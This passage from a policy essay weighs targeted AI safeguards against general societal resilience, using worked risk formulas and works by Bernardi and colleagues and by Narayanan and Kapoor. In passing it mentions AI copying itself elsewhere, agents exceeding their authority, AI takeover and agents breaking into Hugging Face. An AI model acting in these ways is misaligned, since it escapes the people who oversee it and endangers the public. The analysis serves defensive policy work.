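However, companies don't always act on the risks they write about, and they may manage others without mentioning them. Annual reports also cover what might hurt the company, so they are more likely to mention a cyberattack than a coup or an AI takeover. The sample leaves out several leading AI developers because they aren't listed on a stock exchange. Even so, of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment.

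### How far each safeguard reaches

Most safeguards fall somewhere between targeted and general, though the comparison so far has treated them as one or the other. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues point out that measures applied to a model itself, such as securing its weights or filtering its outputs, could reduce many risks at once, because the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons.

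| Safeguard | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Stops some attackers from getting materials | No effect | Helps only if an AI tries to order a pathogen | Almost no effect |
| Securing model weights | Stops thieves from removing a model's refusals | Stops thieves from removing a model's refusals | Makes it harder for an AI to copy itself elsewhere | Keeps a powerful model from some coup plotters and hostile states |
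| Monitoring AI agents | Little effect, since people do the laboratory work | Can catch an agent during an attack | Can catch an agent that exceeds its authority | Can catch some accidents, such as runaway trading |
| Reporting incidents | Warns others about attempted misuse | Spreads news of attacks and flaws | Shows how often agents break their limits | Can reveal hazards that nobody had listed |
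| Backup power and recovery plans | Keeps hospitals running | Limits the damage | Helps against a contained failure but not a takeover | Limits the damage from infrastructure accidents |

This table shows where a safeguard could help, but not how much. For example, monitoring agents might mean giving each one an identifier and logging what it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests this as a way to gather information after release. Monitoring would help only if someone read the logs in time.

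A safeguard's value is the sum, across all domains, of each domain's share of the risk times the fraction of that risk the safeguard removes. The next example compares three measures that cost the same, using invented figures for how much each reduces risk. When S, the combined share of the three named domains, is 0.8, biological weapons hold 30% of the risk, cyberattacks 10%, loss of control 40% and everything else 20%. When S is 0.23, the shares are 9%, 7%, 7% and 77%.

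| Measure | Total risk removed if S = 0.8 | Total risk removed if S = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening, which cuts biological risk by 40% | 12% | 3.6% |
| Weight security, which cuts cyber risk by 20% and all other risk by 10% | 11% | 10.7% |
| Incident reporting, which cuts all risk by 10% | 10% | 10% |

DNA screening is slightly better than the other options if the three domains make up most of the risk, but much worse if they don't. Someone unsure about S would therefore have good reason to start with weight security or incident reporting.

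The broad measures look this effective only because they also reduce the remainder. Model theft has little to do with unemployment or environmental damage. If securing weights cut the remainder by only 2%, it would remove 4.5% of the risk when S is 0.23, less than half of what incident reporting would remove.

These side benefits add a term to the original formula. If safeguards designed for the three domains also remove a fraction u of the remaining risk, the total gain is S × t + (1 − S) × u. With t at 0.5 and u at 0.1, the gain rises from 40% to 42% when S is 0.8, but from 11.5% to 19.2% when S is 0.23. The argument for a short list of safeguards can therefore hold even if the three domains make up a small share of the risk, but only if those safeguards also substantially reduce risk outside them.

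### The case for resilience

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish controlling what AI can do or who can use it from adapting society to abilities that have already spread. They expect control to become harder as models become cheaper to build. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing power to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Developers' safeguards also fail, and restrictions block useful work along with dangerous work.

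Society can adapt to AI by making harmful use harder, preventing it from succeeding, or limiting the damage afterwards. If terrorists used AI to attack infrastructure, for example, governments could detect intruders early, use AI to find and repair flaws, and give hospitals backup power. To guard against a slow loss of control, they could restrict automation in critical jobs, require human approval of important decisions, and remove AI systems that make harmful decisions.

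Adaptation differs from general resilience. DNA screening is a form of adaptation, because it makes a pathogen harder to build regardless of what AI can do, but it only addresses biological risk. Independent audits of models, which are not adaptation, cover many domains. So even if Bernardi and colleagues are right that society should invest more in adaptation, much of the money could still go to safeguards in the three domains.

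In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further: they want governments to focus on resilience and reject most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Much of their programme should help whether AI develops slowly or quickly, including protecting the free press, improving technical expertise in government, building early-warning systems and requiring reports of harm. They also expect defences against human attackers, such as secure infrastructure, to work against misaligned AI.

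They concede that some resilience measures could backfire. Publishing model weights spreads power and helps defenders, but it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. If open release cut a remainder of 20 units by a quarter but raised a loss-of-control risk of 40 units by 15%, it would prevent five units of risk and add six. So g in the formula can be negative for some domains, and its total depends on the same disputed shares as the value of targeted safeguards.

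Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the formula altogether. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They prefer policies that remain useful if the main assumptions are wrong. This is a strong objection to ranking safeguards by a single estimate of S, but a weaker one to the calculation above, which used two very different values to see which measures did well under both. Any budget also implies some judgement about where the risk lies, even if unstated.

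In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan apply the argument to cyberattacks and biological weapons. When computer worms began to spread, people defended themselves with better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan add that models with published weights trail the best models by only a few months, so restrictions gain little time. For biology, they recommend better screening of orders and tracking of dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

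Their own examples include targeted safeguards, so they disagree with supporters of a short list less than it seems. They mainly oppose control over AI models. They also admit that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended now. The essay appeared in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A few months' delay may be more valuable than they acknowledge if defenders use the time to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

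The case for defence also doesn't depend on seeing AI as an ordinary technology. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the policy conclusions of the work it criticises may be correct, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is unusual, defenders can't safely slow down while their adversaries speed up.

### Why general measures may be too weak against the worst events

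General measures, such as plans for restoring hospital power after a blackout, may remove much of the risk from moderate disasters but very little from the largest, because no recovery plan helps after human extinction. In the earlier example of ten equal hazards, suppose resilience prevents half of the events with 10,000 or one million deaths, but only 5% of those with 100 million.

| Deaths in the event | Expected events in ten years, for each hazard | Expected deaths | Events prevented | Deaths prevented |
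|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 500 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.00005 | 5,000 |
| Total | 0.111 | 111,000 | 0.055 (50%) | 10,500 (9%) |

So g is 50% if we count catastrophes and 9% if we count deaths. A safeguard that prevented half of the largest events and no others would prevent 45% of the deaths but less than 1% of the events. Even if supporters of targeted safeguards and supporters of resilience agreed about how well each intervention worked, each side could make its own approach look better by choosing how to measure risk.

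Bernardi and colleagues recognise that AI may create dangers faster than institutions can respond, and that some harm may be permanent. They note that society took decades to act against smoking after its effects became widely understood. Society could still act after that delay because smoking never threatened the governments and health services that had to respond. A severe pandemic or an AI takeover might disable them.

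General capacity can still matter in very large disasters. In the earlier epidemic example, quarantine ended the outbreak. Resilience could be especially valuable if Bales is right about interacting harms, since halving the chance of each of the five harms in the earlier example cut the danger by about three-quarters. A modest improvement against every hazard could then achieve more than a strong safeguard against one.

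Those benefits require preparation, and the readiness assessment in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that little has been done. As of 31 August 2026, its readiness figures were about a quarter for incident reporting, about 40% for emergency response and recovery, and less than 30% for sharing information and holding exercises across borders. Experts in the 2024 survey rated incident reporting highest of all the measures. Low readiness leaves plenty of room for easy early gains, but it also makes the survey's assumption of good execution look doubtful.

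Researchers have begun to work on measuring resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the capacities that help a society withstand shocks from advanced AI, then designing ways to measure them. The results could help governments find their weakest points. Calculating g from them would still require separate estimates of how many deaths each improvement prevents in moderate disasters and in the very largest ones.
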